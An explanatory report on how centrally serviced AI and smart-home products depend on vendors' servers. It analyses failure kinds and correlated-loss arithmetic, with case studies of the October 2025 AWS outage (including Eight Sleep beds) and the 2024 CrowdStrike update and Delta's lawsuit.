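# When AI products depend on their makers: outages, forced updates, shutdowns and recalls in homes and workplaces

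## How an AI product depends on its maker after it is sold

A centrally serviced product is one that needs its vendor's servers, updates or permission to keep working after the sale. The vendor is the company that sells the product and controls its servers and software. Examples include chatbots, voice assistants, many home robots, cars that receive software updates over the air, and household goods such as smart beds. Buyers may own the hardware outright and still lose the use of it because of a data centre fault or the vendor's bankruptcy.

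A great many people now use such products. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, has 1.2 billion weekly users. *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*, a page from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, reports more than 600 million devices with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The Alexa figure is for devices, not people, and some of those devices are surely unused.

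### The path of a command

When someone tells an Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, to switch off the kitchen light, a chip in the speaker does the first part of the speech processing. The speaker then sends the request through the home router to Amazon's servers. A failure before the request reaches those servers, such as a broken speaker, a power cut or a dropped broadband line, leaves only one household without its assistant.

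The request leaves the house even when the lamp and the speaker are in the same room, partly because of the router. *TORCHLIGHT* (2025), a study of attacks on connected devices, describes the usual arrangement, in which home devices sit behind a router that hides them from the wider internet. A phone on a train therefore cannot contact a lamp directly, so both connect to the vendor's server, which passes messages between them. Many household devices also have too little computing power to process or store much themselves. Neither reason is specific to AI, so quite simple products have the same weakness.

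Amazon's servers match the request to an account and a particular lamp. According to AWS, Alexa's back-end logic runs on Lambda, a service that runs short programs on demand, and its data is stored in a database called DynamoDB. Another AWS service issues the digital certificates that identify smart-home devices. A fault in any of these can stop the command even if the speaker, the broadband line and the AI model are working. Amazon owns AWS, its cloud provider, but many other vendors rent cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft or a competitor, so otherwise unrelated products can stop working at the same time. A component that several products or services rely on is called a shared dependency.

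The assistant also depends on AI models. Alexa+, its current version, uses large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Amazon says its routing system sends each request to whichever model suits it, among them Amazon's own Nova and Anthropic's Claude. Running a large model requires further systems. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes a setup at Microsoft in which a gateway receives the request, a load balancer picks a machine with room for it, and an inference engine runs the model.

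They also classified 156 serious incidents on that platform from April to June 2025. About 60% began in the inference engine, and some 40% of those were timeouts. Another 20% or so came from infrastructure, such as bad machines, and the rest from misconfigured models and operational mistakes. The incidents were well contained, with about 96% affecting a single endpoint (an address at which a model takes requests). But the sample includes only incidents graded 2 or 2.5, on a scale where 0 is the worst, so it is weak evidence about the rare failure that takes down everything at once.

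To turn off the kitchen light, Amazon's software still has to convert the model's output into instructions for outside services and devices, such as Philips Hue lamps or Roborock vacuum cleaners. If another company made the lamp, the instruction may also pass through that company's servers before it comes back through the router. *Towards Energy-Efficient and Low-Latency Voice-Controlled Smart Homes* (2025) concludes that Alexa and similar assistants are unusable when either the network or the cloud fails if their voice control relies wholly on the cloud.

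Because every link has to work, small failure rates add up. Suppose a command to turn off a light passes through five links, each of which works 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the others. Each link is down for about nine hours a year. All five work at the same time 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%, of the time, so the command fails and the light stays on for about 44 hours a year.

A robot that relies on the cloud must keep its balance and grip while it waits for an answer. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a large model in the cloud takes in the camera images and the instruction and responds in under 160 milliseconds, and a small decoder on the robot's own computer turns the response into movements. The whole process takes about 250 milliseconds from camera to movement. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot AI, explains why such hybrids divide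 the work this way. The loop that controls the motors runs tens of times a second and allows a few tens of milliseconds per step, but a round trip to the cloud averages about 100 milliseconds and sometimes takes far longer. That delay is acceptable for planning but too long for motor control. A lost connection should therefore stop a robot that runs wholly from the cloud, while a hybrid should stay upright but have nothing new to do.

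A robot that runs its AI on board can still depend on its maker. 1X's *NEO*, the product page of a humanoid home robot, lists a powerful onboard computer and a built-in language model. It also lists an "Expert Mode", in which someone at 1X remotely guides the robot through chores it can't do on its own. An owner who relies on Expert Mode for the laundry needs 1X to stay in business, even though the robot has its own computer.

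### Four kinds of failure

The owner's loss depends a good deal on how long a failure lasts and whether anyone can undo it. These two factors divide failures into four kinds.

- An outage is a period in which a service is unavailable or badly degraded for many users. It ends, usually within hours or days, and the product then works as before.
- A forced update is a change to software or to an AI model that the vendor makes and the user cannot refuse or reverse. The product may lose a feature or behave differently, and a faulty update can stop it altogether.
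- End of service is the permanent withdrawal of something the product needs, such as its servers, a particular AI model or its security updates. The vendor may choose this or may simply go bankrupt. A bricked device is one whose hardware is sound but which no longer works because its software or servers are gone.
- A recall is a maker's formal duty or decision to remedy a safety defect in products already sold. The remedy may be an over-the-air update, which is new software that arrives through a network connection, or it may require a visit to a workshop.

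The kinds overlap. A recall can arrive as a forced update, and a bad forced update can cause an outage.

In March 2025, Amazon removed a setting that had kept voice recordings on Echo speakers instead of sending them to the cloud. SecurityWeek reported that the setting had worked on only three Echo models, in English and in the United States, and that by Amazon's count fewer than 0.03% of customers used it. This forced update affected few people, but they could not keep the setting on a speaker they had already paid for.

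### Why vendors centralise

The Washington Times (2025) reported that Amazon told customers by email it was making the change because new generative AI features need the computing power of its cloud. In general, the size of AI models is probably the strongest reason to run them centrally. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* compares a well-known robot model that has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model acquires in training) with one that has 7.4 million and runs in real time on a robot's own hardware.

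A robot could carry a bigger processor, but Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, list weight, cost, heat and power as obstacles. They cite a finding that running the model on board can cut a robot's operating time by up to 45%. In their tests, the chips that fit in a robot took up to three times as long as server hardware. A single server with four processors handled as many as 64 robots while meeting the deadline for 98% of requests. Sharing a server this way gives the buyer a lighter, cheaper robot with a better model.

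A model that is too large for a robot can still run on a server on site, though. Adamopoulos and colleagues designed their system for a factory with the server on the premises, so their results are a good reason to move the model off the robot, but not to move it into the vendor's data centre. Some models can also run on the robot itself. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes a navigation model that ran both on a remote server, with an average delay of 196 milliseconds, and on board, with an average of 204. The remote version had occasional spikes in delay, and the onboard version was steadier.

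Security is a second reason for a product to stay connected to its vendor. When someone finds a flaw in the product's software, a vendor with a working update channel can fix it on every machine within days, even those whose owners would never have installed the fix themselves. Devices that do without a vendor's cloud, such as home storage boxes and video recorders, are at risk because owners expose them directly to the internet to reach them remotely. *TORCHLIGHT* concerns real attacks on such devices.

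Vendors also like regular income. Constellation Research's *Amazon's Alexa gets a brain transplant, showcases Amazon Bedrock, Nova* gave the launch price of Alexa+ as $19.99 a month, or nothing extra for Amazon Prime members. 1X priced NEO at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to subscribe, so forty months of subscription cost about as much as the robot. A subscription spares the customer a large upfront payment and covers the monthly cost of running servers. It also gives the vendor a motive to keep the product dependent on those servers, since customers could stop paying and keep using a product that worked without them.

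The last reason is learning from the whole fleet, which can benefit users greatly because it gives each robot far more data than it could gather in its own kitchen. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots pooled their successes and failures through a cloud system, which used them to improve one shared model and sent it back to every robot. The success rate on a phone-packaging task rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 trials on robots that had contributed no training data. People still had to reset the workspace and mark each attempt as a success or a failure, but they did not have to demonstrate the task again.

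### What a failure costs

Loss of use is what the user loses while a product is unusable, including income, as distinct from the price of the product. A simple formula gives its expected size over a year:

expected loss = p × h × v × u

Here p is the chance of a failure during the year, h is its length in hours, v is the value of the service per hour, and u is the share of that value that no fallback replaces. A fallback is anything that lets the user carry on without the service, such as a manual control, a second supplier or the skill to do the task unaided.

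Suppose an AI service is worth $20 an hour to a bookkeeper, who can recover three-quarters of that by working the old way. Each hour without the service then costs $5, so a 50% chance each year of an eight-hour outage has an expected cost of 0.5 × 8 × $5, or $20 a year. A 2% annual chance that the vendor withdraws the service for good has the same expected cost if finding and learning a replacement takes 200 working hours. With no fallback, each risk would cost $80 a year. The rare, long failure matters as much as the common, short one, although the bookkeeper has probably experienced only the short one.

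Good values for these terms are hard to find. Counts of user complaints give some indication of the chance of failure. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises an analysis by the measurement company Ookla of problem reports on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot in the United States. Ookla counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its median number of reports, and found six in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, but it had drawn almost no reports in early 2025 because far fewer people used it. The median covers the whole period, so a fast-growing service crosses its threshold more easily towards the end even if it is no less reliable, and growth in use probably explains some of the rise.

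The share that no fallback replaces is even harder to estimate, because it varies from task to task. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten frequent users in South Korea work for four days without language models. They went back to search engines, asked other people, accepted rougher writing, and put some tasks off until the study was over. Postponing a task is a smaller loss than abandoning it, but the formula does not distinguish the two. One participant would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week. This suggests that for some work fallbacks replace almost nothing, and that studies of volunteers who know the dates in advance will understate the harm of an unexpected outage.

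### Separate failures and shared ones

The formula gives only an average, which doesn't show whether the losses come steadily or all at once. If 100,000 households each have a 1% chance of losing a device in a given year, and the failures are independent (batteries wear out, children drop things), the expected number of losses is 100,000 × 0.01, or 1,000. The standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around that average, is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31. In roughly nineteen years out of twenty, between 940 and 1,060 households lose their device.

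If all the devices instead depend on one server with a 1% chance each year of closing for good, the average loss is still 1,000 devices a year. But in 99 years out of 100 no household loses its device, and in the remaining year all 100,000 lose theirs together. The standard deviation is now about 9,950 devices.

A few workshops can handle the independent failures, which come to about a thousand a year, or twenty a week. At their capacity of 25 devices a week, they would need 77 years to get through 100,000, and repairs would not help because the hardware is not faulty.

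Substitutes run short for a similar reason. Shops stock enough for ordinary sales, and neighbours can lend only machines that still work. A second AI supplier helps only if it has spare capacity and does not fail at the same time. So the last term of the loss formula, the share that no fallback replaces, tends to rise with the number of people who lose service at once. Two products with the same average number of failed devices a year can therefore do quite different amounts of harm, depending on how many fail together.

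The difference is starker for an insurer. If a replacement costs $500 and each household pays a premium of $5.50 a year, the insurer collects $550,000 a year, enough to replace 1,100 devices. If the devices fail independently, the insurer runs short in fewer than one year in a thousand. With the shared server, the bad year costs $50 million, or about ninety years of premiums, and it may be the first year. The insurer has to find that capital in advance, pass the risk to someone else, or exclude such failures from the policy.

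When a shared server is down temporarily, a single repair restores service for everyone, whereas a thousand broken devices need a thousand repairs. A professionally run server may also be much less likely to fail than a household gadget, which lowers the average loss but not the loss in a year when the server does fail.

Real products have both local failures, which affect one unit, and shared failures, which affect many at once. In the 96-robot experiment, local faults occurred every 22 minutes on average, but only 1.3% of total robot time was lost because the other robots kept working. The robots also relied on shared cloud computing, and a failure there would have affected many of them at once. For N households, each with failure chance p, and a correlation of ρ between any two households' failures, the variance of the number of failures (the square of the standard deviation) is N × p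 × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]. A correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation in the example from 31 to about 995, nearly as large as the average number of failures.

Buyers can seldom see that correlation, because products from competing vendors may run on the same rented cloud. According to Ookla's analysis, users of AI services quickly saw the effects of two cloud failures in October 2025, Amazon's on the 20th and Microsoft's on the 29th.

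## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025 and the devices that stopped working at home

The Amazon cloud outage of 20 October 2025 lasted from 2:48 a.m. to 5:20 p.m. US Eastern time. It started with one wrong entry in an internet directory at Amazon Web Services. People lost banking apps, call-centre lines, doorbell alerts and control of their beds' temperature. According to BNN Bloomberg (2025), the complaint-tracking site Downdetector counted over 4 million users and a thousand companies reporting problems.

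### An empty record in Virginia

AWS groups its data centres into regions, and the one that failed was US-EAST-1, in Northern Virginia. *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025), an analysis by Parametrix, an insurance firm that monitors cloud services, describes it as the largest AWS region and notes that many supposedly global AWS services depend on it for sign-in and control. A fault in Virginia can therefore affect customers on other continents.

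The outage began in DynamoDB, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) database service that also holds Alexa's data. Programs look up DynamoDB by name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which gives them the numerical addresses of particular machines. Those machines change constantly, so AWS uses software to update the directory entries automatically. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) explains how that software emptied DynamoDB's entry.

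One program, the DNS Planner, regularly makes a plan listing the machines and the share of traffic each should get. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, write the latest plan into the directory. They run in separate groups of data centres, so updates continue if one copy fails. Before it starts writing, each Enactor checks once that its plan is newer than the one in place.

That night one Enactor ran into unusual delays and was still working through an old plan while the Planner produced many newer ones. A second Enactor applied the newest plan and began a clean-up that deletes plans many generations old. At the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and overwrote the new plan with its old one, because its check was long out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which removed every address in the entry. This was a race condition, a fault in which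 the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

The deletion also left the software in a state that stopped all three Enactors from writing a correct entry, and engineers had to fix the problem by hand. Having three copies protected AWS against the loss of a data centre but not against a bad entry, because all three wrote to the same entry.

Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 5:25 a.m., and DynamoDB was working for everyone by 5:40, less than three hours after it failed. Other AWS services had broken in the meantime and did not recover by themselves, so problems continued for nearly twelve more hours.

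The most important service affected was EC2, which rents out virtual servers. EC2 keeps a short-term "lease" on each of its physical machines and renews it every few minutes through a check that needs the DynamoDB database. While the database was down, the leases ran out, and EC2 can't start a new virtual server on a machine without one. When the database came back, EC2 tried to renew so many leases across the region that renewals timed out before they finished, and every failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming requests and restarted some of the managing machines, and by 8:28 a.m. EC2 had renewed the leases.

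New servers then started without working network connections, because the system that sends out network settings had its own backlog. Load balancers drop any server that fails a health check, so they dropped healthy servers whose settings had not arrived, restored them at the next check and then dropped them again. The extra work overloaded the health-check system, which then removed capacity that customers needed. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 12:36 p.m.

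Virtual servers already running at 2:48 a.m. kept running all day. Parametrix found that the second phase was therefore fairly quiet for businesses with a fixed set of servers. Businesses that add servers as the morning gets busier could not add them.

### Beds that stayed hot

Eight Sleep sells the Pod, a mattress cover that heats or cools the sleeper with water pumped from a unit beside the bed. SlashGear's *The Amazon Web Services Outage Even Broke People's Beds* (2025) reports that a full set, with a base that raises and lowers the mattress, can cost more than $7,000. The Pod's AI, Autopilot, adjusts the temperature through the night. It relies on a deep-learning algorithm in the cloud, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243*.

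Pingoru's *Eight Sleep incident* (2025) reproduces the company's status log. From 3 to 5 a.m. Eastern time, when most American owners were presumably in bed, some Pods and their controls were unreachable. Some features stayed degraded until 7 a.m., and problems continued on and off all day. The last app features came back at 11:53 p.m., nearly six hours after Amazon declared its services normal.

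One owner wrote that their girlfriend's side of the bed had set itself to 110°F and would not turn down. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that other people could not lower their beds from the sitting position, and that one woman unplugged hers. The Washington Post, as quoted by Hotel Dive, also cited reports of flashing lights and wake-up alarms. Most of this comes from individual social media posts, which are better evidence of how the beds failed than of how many did. The chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, referred only to "some of our users".

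The Pod has physical buttons, but Tom's Guide's *5 surprising victims of the AWS outage* explains that they needed an internet connection to change anything. Pressing one sent a signal to the company's servers, which then sent an instruction to the water unit a few feet away, much as with the Alexa command for the kitchen light. When the servers were out of reach, the bed stayed at its last setting, which was harmless if the sleeper was already comfortable but miserable if the bed was warming up. Unplugging it stopped both the heating and the cooling, and would not have lowered a raised base.

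Eight Sleep's *Can I cancel my Autopilot Membership?*, a help page updated in August 2026, says that every Pod comes with a 12-month commitment to Autopilot. A customer who later cancels keeps a manual temperature dial but loses the schedule, automatic adjustments, alarms and sleep reports. In 2026 Eight Sleep was charging $2,899 for the Pod 6 and $299 a year for the Autopilot plan sold with it. The outage stopped the dial as well as the subscription features. Only the subscription features had a good technical reason to need the cloud, because working out someone's sleep phase from a night of sensor readings takes heavy computing, while changing the temperature of the Pod's water doesn't.

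Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof* describes Backup Mode, which lets the phone app control the Pod over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link that needs no server. The company began releasing it on 21 or 22 October, within two days of the outage, as a software update for the Pod 3, 4 and 5. Owners needed no new hardware, which suggests that the beds could have had local control from the start. The quick fix did depend on the company's system for sending updates.

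In a cloud outage, Backup Mode lets the owner switch the Pod on or off, set the temperature, flatten the base and silence an alarm. The bed stores its sensor data and sends it to the servers later. Autopilot and the bedtime schedule do not run, and the owner cannot set a new alarm. The owner still has to use the phone to control the bed. In a post quoted by Gizmodo, one owner had asked for the bed's own buttons to work offline, but the company's description of Backup Mode does not mention them.

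Backup Mode comes on by itself after a Pod has been without Wi-Fi for five minutes, but if the cloud fails, Eight Sleep's incident team has to enable it. That works during an Amazon outage if the company has staff on duty, but would be little use if the company had closed. An owner who knew to turn off the router might get around this, since a bed without Wi-Fi should switch over automatically.

Smart beds can be designed to keep their basic functions without Wi-Fi. Sleep Number, a competitor, tells customers that they can still adjust the firmness of its beds and move the adjustable base when offline, and that they lose mainly sleep reports and some smart features.

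The fallback is easy to build because a Pod without its AI is still a heated and cooled mattress. Many AI products, such as chatbots, have no manual setting to use when the model is unavailable. ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity also went down that morning, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

### What still worked in other homes

Amazon's own devices worked poorly. Alexa depends on AWS's Lambda service as well as DynamoDB, and Lambda had errors in both phases of the outage. TechRadar's *Amazon fixes huge AWS outage that broke much of the internet* (2025) quotes a Reddit thread in which Echo owners said they could not set alarms and had to turn the lights off by hand. The wall switches still worked, but a missed alarm was a worse problem because someone who relies on an alarm may not find out that it failed until too late.

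Users of Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, could also miss the failure. The app showed a connection error, but one TechRadar writer, who works in headphones and relies on Ring to know when the post arrives, noticed only because the usual morning alerts had not come. Visitors could still knock, but households that used the cameras for security lost them without any warning from the devices.

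*Is SmartThings having issues?* (2025) is a thread on the user forum for SmartThings, Samsung's system for linking lights, switches and sensors. Several people there found that some automatic routines still ran while the app could not control the same devices. The routines that kept working used Zigbee, a short-range radio standard, and ran on a hub in the house. The app always went through the cloud, even when the hub and device communicated locally. Other owners lost all their routines, so local control was not dependable either. One person also had Home Assistant, a second system that ran entirely at home and never stopped. When Alexa failed, another could still control the same devices through Apple's Siri, because that route did not use Alexa's cloud.

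Cats could still use the Litter-Robot, a self-cleaning litter box, during the outage, but accounts conflict over whether it kept cleaning itself. Its maker, Whisker, said that all the machine's functions would continue and only the app would lag. The Tom's Guide reporter wrote that it stopped cleaning.

Similar failures had disrupted home devices before. The Star's *How Amazon outage left smart homes not so smart after all* (2021) described an AWS failure in December 2021 that left thousands of Americans without working fridges, Roomba vacuum cleaners and doorbells. In June 2025, a fault in Eight Sleep's servers kept at least one customer awake.

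### Work and income

The worst three hours of the outage came before dawn in the United States, when smart beds were in use and most offices were closed. In Britain it was breakfast time on a Monday. Customers of Lloyds and Halifax could not get into their bank accounts, and Downdetector showed a surge of complaints about the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs. Later in the day more than 5,700 people reported trouble with Venmo, an American payment app, and about two-fifths of them could not log in. OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025) also lists the share-trading app Robinhood and the McDonald's app among the affected services.

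United Airlines' online check-in stopped working. Delta had trouble mostly with its website and reported minor delays. Both disruptions were far smaller than the one in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights.

Call centres have perhaps the clearest record of interrupted work, because AWS itself described what happened to Connect, its service that handles calls for other businesses. Callers heard busy tones, error messages or silence, and some agents could not sign in. Connect partly recovered in the early morning, but it failed again at 10:04 a.m. and was not fully restored until 4:20 p.m., so the second failure covered most of an East Coast working day.

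There is less evidence about people who earn money through a platform. Amazon confirmed that the outage also affected its shopping site in the early hours, and a SmartThings owner mentioned that Amazon's checkout would not work. Independent sellers could not sell to that customer at the time, though the customer may well have returned later. Parametrix lists disruptions to ride-matching at Lyft and to ordering and tills at McDonald's and other restaurants. A driver's loss is harder to recover than a seller's, because commuters who gave up on Lyft that morning did not need the same ride later. None of these accounts includes a figure for any one driver's or seller's losses.

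Some workplaces managed well because the older method was still available. The Premier League match between West Ham and Brentford began without its semi-automated offside system, and the officials went back to the virtual lines they had used in earlier seasons.

### Three estimates of the loss

Parametrix put the losses of US companies at $500 million to $650 million. It monitors more than 7,000 providers of cloud services and software, about 30% of which had some disruption, and it combined those records with a model of what downtime costs. The firm sells insurance that pays a fixed sum when monitors detect an outage, so it benefits if outages look expensive. Its figure leaves out companies outside the US, including the British banks whose services failed during business hours.

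CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, estimated that insurers might pay between $38 million and $581 million for the outage, and thought the lower end more likely. It ran the event through a model of insurers' portfolios and concluded that nearly 70,000 organisations were probably affected, over 2,000 of them large. The estimate omits uninsured firms and losses too brief to claim. The top of the range is about fifteen times the bottom because so little was known three days after the event.

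The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leads to estimated losses of $75 million per hour* reports a third widely circulated number, an estimate for eight companies by Tenscope, a design agency. Amazon accounts for $72.8 million of it. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to about $638 billion, which matches Amazon's total sales for 2024, so the agency seems simply to have divided annual revenue by hours. Amazon would have lost that much only if every sale in every country had stopped and no customer had tried again later, so the figure is close to worthless as an estimate of losses.

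All three estimates cover only companies, and only some of what the loss formula counts as their loss of use. They leave out households' losses, such as a ruined night's sleep, a missed alarm or an hour spent restarting a router that was not at fault.

The outage was also short. Actuarial Review cites a 2017 estimate by the insurance market Lloyd's that an extreme interruption of cloud services could cost $15 billion to $121 billion worldwide. The estimate is old, but its lower end is more than twenty times the Parametrix figure.

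### Who received compensation

When a service falls below a promised level of availability, cloud providers usually compensate customers with service credits, which are discounts on a later bill. The size of the credit depends on what the customer pays for the service, not on how much the customer lost. DynamoDB was down for just under three hours, or about 0.4% of October. If a contract gives a 10% credit for a month like that, a shop with a $1,000 database bill gets a $100 credit.

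Large customers can bargain for more relief, but Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* (2025) reports that contracts with a company of Amazon's size may give smaller firms little or none. CyberCube predicted that Amazon would reimburse companies for the downtime, partly to avoid lawsuits. Insurance was not much help either. Parametrix notes that most cyber policies start paying only after a waiting period of 8 to 12 hours, which is longer than either phase of the outage. It timed the two phases at about 2.6 and 7.5 hours.

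A business could instead pay for a second supplier. Aimee Cardwell, a security executive interviewed by Bloomberg Government, would switch to a backup system for an outage of more than twelve hours but was unsure that a four-hour one justified the money. That is reasonable for a company weighing its own costs, but a vendor that reasons this way doesn't count its customers' bad night unless they complain loudly or go elsewhere.

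Device owners had no contract with AWS, so any credit for the outage would have gone to Eight Sleep. The company apologized in its status log but did not mention payment there. Franceschetti promised in his post to restore the features and make the Pod outage-proof. A subscription refund would have been small anyway, since $299 a year is 82 cents a night. For owners, a more useful question than compensation is probably whether the law should require products like this to work offline.

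### After October 2025

AWS switched off the faulty DNS software worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once and to add new tests of EC2's recovery. Nine days after the AWS outage, Microsoft's cloud also had a large failure, after a bug in a safety check let a mistaken configuration change through.

AWS does not seem to have had a similar outage in the first half of 2026. It promises to publish a summary of any event with broad and significant effects on customers, and in July 2026 the October outage was still the most recent event on its list.

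Eight Sleep had a smaller fault on 30 December 2025, when devices had trouble connecting for about an hour, according to IsDown's *Device Connectivity Degradation* (2025). Pingoru's *Eight Sleep Outage History* counts 20 incidents in the two years to June 2026, with 36 hours and 38 minutes of downtime, or 99.8% availability. Some of those incidents, including the entries for April and May 2026, were only tests. The downtime total also leaves out the two hours before dawn during the October outage when people could not turn down the temperature of their beds, because Pingoru records that outage as starting at 1:23 p.m.

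## Faulty updates sent to every machine: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Jeep in 2025

In the Amazon outage, customers' devices were undamaged and worked again once AWS had repaired its servers. A faulty update breaks the customer's machine, and the vendor may then be unable to reach it. On 19 July 2024 this happened to about 8.5 million Windows computers running Falcon, a security program from the American company CrowdStrike. In October 2025 a faulty update caused some Jeep hybrids to lose drive power, but Jeep could still reach the cars and withdrew the update within about a day.

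### The twenty-first field

Falcon's sensor, the part that runs on each computer, looks for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor, which include the program code and some AI models. Between versions, it sends small content files that describe suspicious behaviour. These files contain data but no program code, and they are separate from the AI models. CrowdStrike's failure was therefore not an AI failure, though an AI product updated the same way could fail similarly.

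CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to sensor version 7.11, released that February. This version added a template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

For almost five months this did no harm. Every pattern that used the template had a wildcard in the last field, meaning that any value would do, so the sensor never needed to read it. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases had the same wildcard and missed the problem. On 19 July the failure went as follows:

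1. At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a content file with a pattern that required a particular value in field 21.
2. The program that checks content files before release had compared this one with the template's definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed it.
3. On each computer, the sensor loaded the file and tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20. It read whatever lay in memory beyond the end of the list, an error called an out-of-bounds read. The code had no check to prevent this.
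4. Windows crashed. In an ordinary program, such an error usually closes only that program, but this part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Restarting usually did not help, because the computer crashed again before it could download a correction. The bad file was already on the disk, and Falcon's driver loads early in start-up so that it can catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do.

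CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. The file did not affect Macs, Linux machines, or computers that were switched off or offline throughout that time.

### Customers who had chosen to wait

Many companies avoid new software in case it has faults. Falcon let them install the latest sensor version or stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that this setting covered only the sensor. Content files went to every customer at once, so a company two versions behind received the same bad file as everyone else. By July, even a company that far behind would normally have been running version 7.11 or later.

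CrowdStrike was much more careful with sensor versions than with content files. It ran each version on its own computers first, then gave it to early adopters, and then offered it to all customers. Each version also went through Microsoft's certification tests, but those used the content files current at the time, so they did not cover a file written months later. CrowdStrike seems to have treated content files as safer because they contained only data. But the sensor's code had to read that data, and a value it could not handle crashed the computer, just as bad code would have.

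### Repair by hand

To repair a computer, someone had to start it in Windows' safe mode, delete the file and restart it. Many companies encrypt their disks, and each encrypted machine needed its own recovery key. If each repair takes 15 minutes, a company with 10,000 crashed computers needs 2,500 hours of work, which would take 50 technicians more than six eight-hour days. The time per machine largely determines how long a big organisation is out of action, though it hardly matters to a household with one laptop.

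Many systems came back within hours. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that by 29 July the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete after ten days.

### The damage

Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, the figure given in Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*, and said this was less than 1% of all Windows computers. The disruption was so large because Falcon's customers are mostly organisations, including airlines, banks, broadcasters and hospitals, and one crashed airline check-in desk can hold up hundreds of people.

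The most quoted cost estimate is $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Gizmodo repeats the figure without a source, but it came from Parametrix, the insurance firm that later estimated the cost of the Amazon outage. Parametrix excluded Microsoft's own losses and expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the total. CyberCube put insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. The $5.4 billion is more than eight times the top of Parametrix's range for the Amazon outage, although it covers fewer companies. Any bias in Parametrix's models should affect both of its estimates, so the comparison is probably more reliable than either number.

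Hospitals are the one sector with a peer-reviewed count of disruptions. Researchers at the University of California San Diego scanned the internet-visible parts of hospital networks before, during and after the outage. In *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, they reported disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patient care, such as access to health records. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed that the networks ran its software, and Microsoft's cloud had a separate fault at around the same time, so some of the disruptions may have had other causes. The count could also be too low, because the scans could not detect failures on internal machines, such as a computer at a nurse's desk. The study did not measure harm to patients.

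Delta Air Lines was hit hardest among US airlines. According to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, the disruption affected 1.4 million Delta passengers. Delta puts the cost at $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, less $50 million saved on fuel, for a net loss of $500 million, or about $71,000 per cancelled flight. Delta produced the estimate for a dispute in which a larger loss helps its case.

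Delta's cancellations went on for five days, while other airlines recovered sooner. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame outdated computer systems at Delta and say the airline turned down offers of help. If they are right, Delta was responsible for part of its recovery time, although CrowdStrike caused the initial crash.

### Delta's lawsuit and the liability cap

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. Their contract limits what either side can recover and excludes indirect losses, which could include much of the revenue from cancelled flights. CrowdStrike's lawyer says the company could owe at most single-digit millions of dollars, which is less than 2% of the loss Delta claims.

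Under a cap like this, the vendor owes the same for an outage that costs its customer $20 million as for one that costs $500 million. Vendors have a reasonable case for caps, since a company that had to cover every customer's lost revenue might charge far more or go bankrupt after one mistake. But a cap weakens the vendor's financial incentive to prevent the largest failures.

TechTarget reports that the cap would not apply if Delta proved gross negligence or wilful misconduct. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let the gross negligence claim go ahead, citing Delta's argument that a test on a single computer would have exposed the error. CrowdStrike's own analysis supports that argument. The company had checked the file against a definition but had not run it in the part of the sensor that would read it, and any computer with the right sensor version would have crashed. It is less clear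 whether omitting that test amounts to gross negligence, because earlier files had passed the same checks and worked.

The judge also allowed a claim of computer trespass. Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates, so CrowdStrike had no permission to install this one, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike can reply that the opt-out applied only to sensor versions. The judge let part of the fraud claim proceed too, but she was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments for damages beyond the contract. Her ruling decided only whether the claims could proceed, and she applied the "indulgent standards" of that early stage, as quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. In a quarterly report filed in June 2026, CrowdStrike said the two sides were still exchanging evidence.

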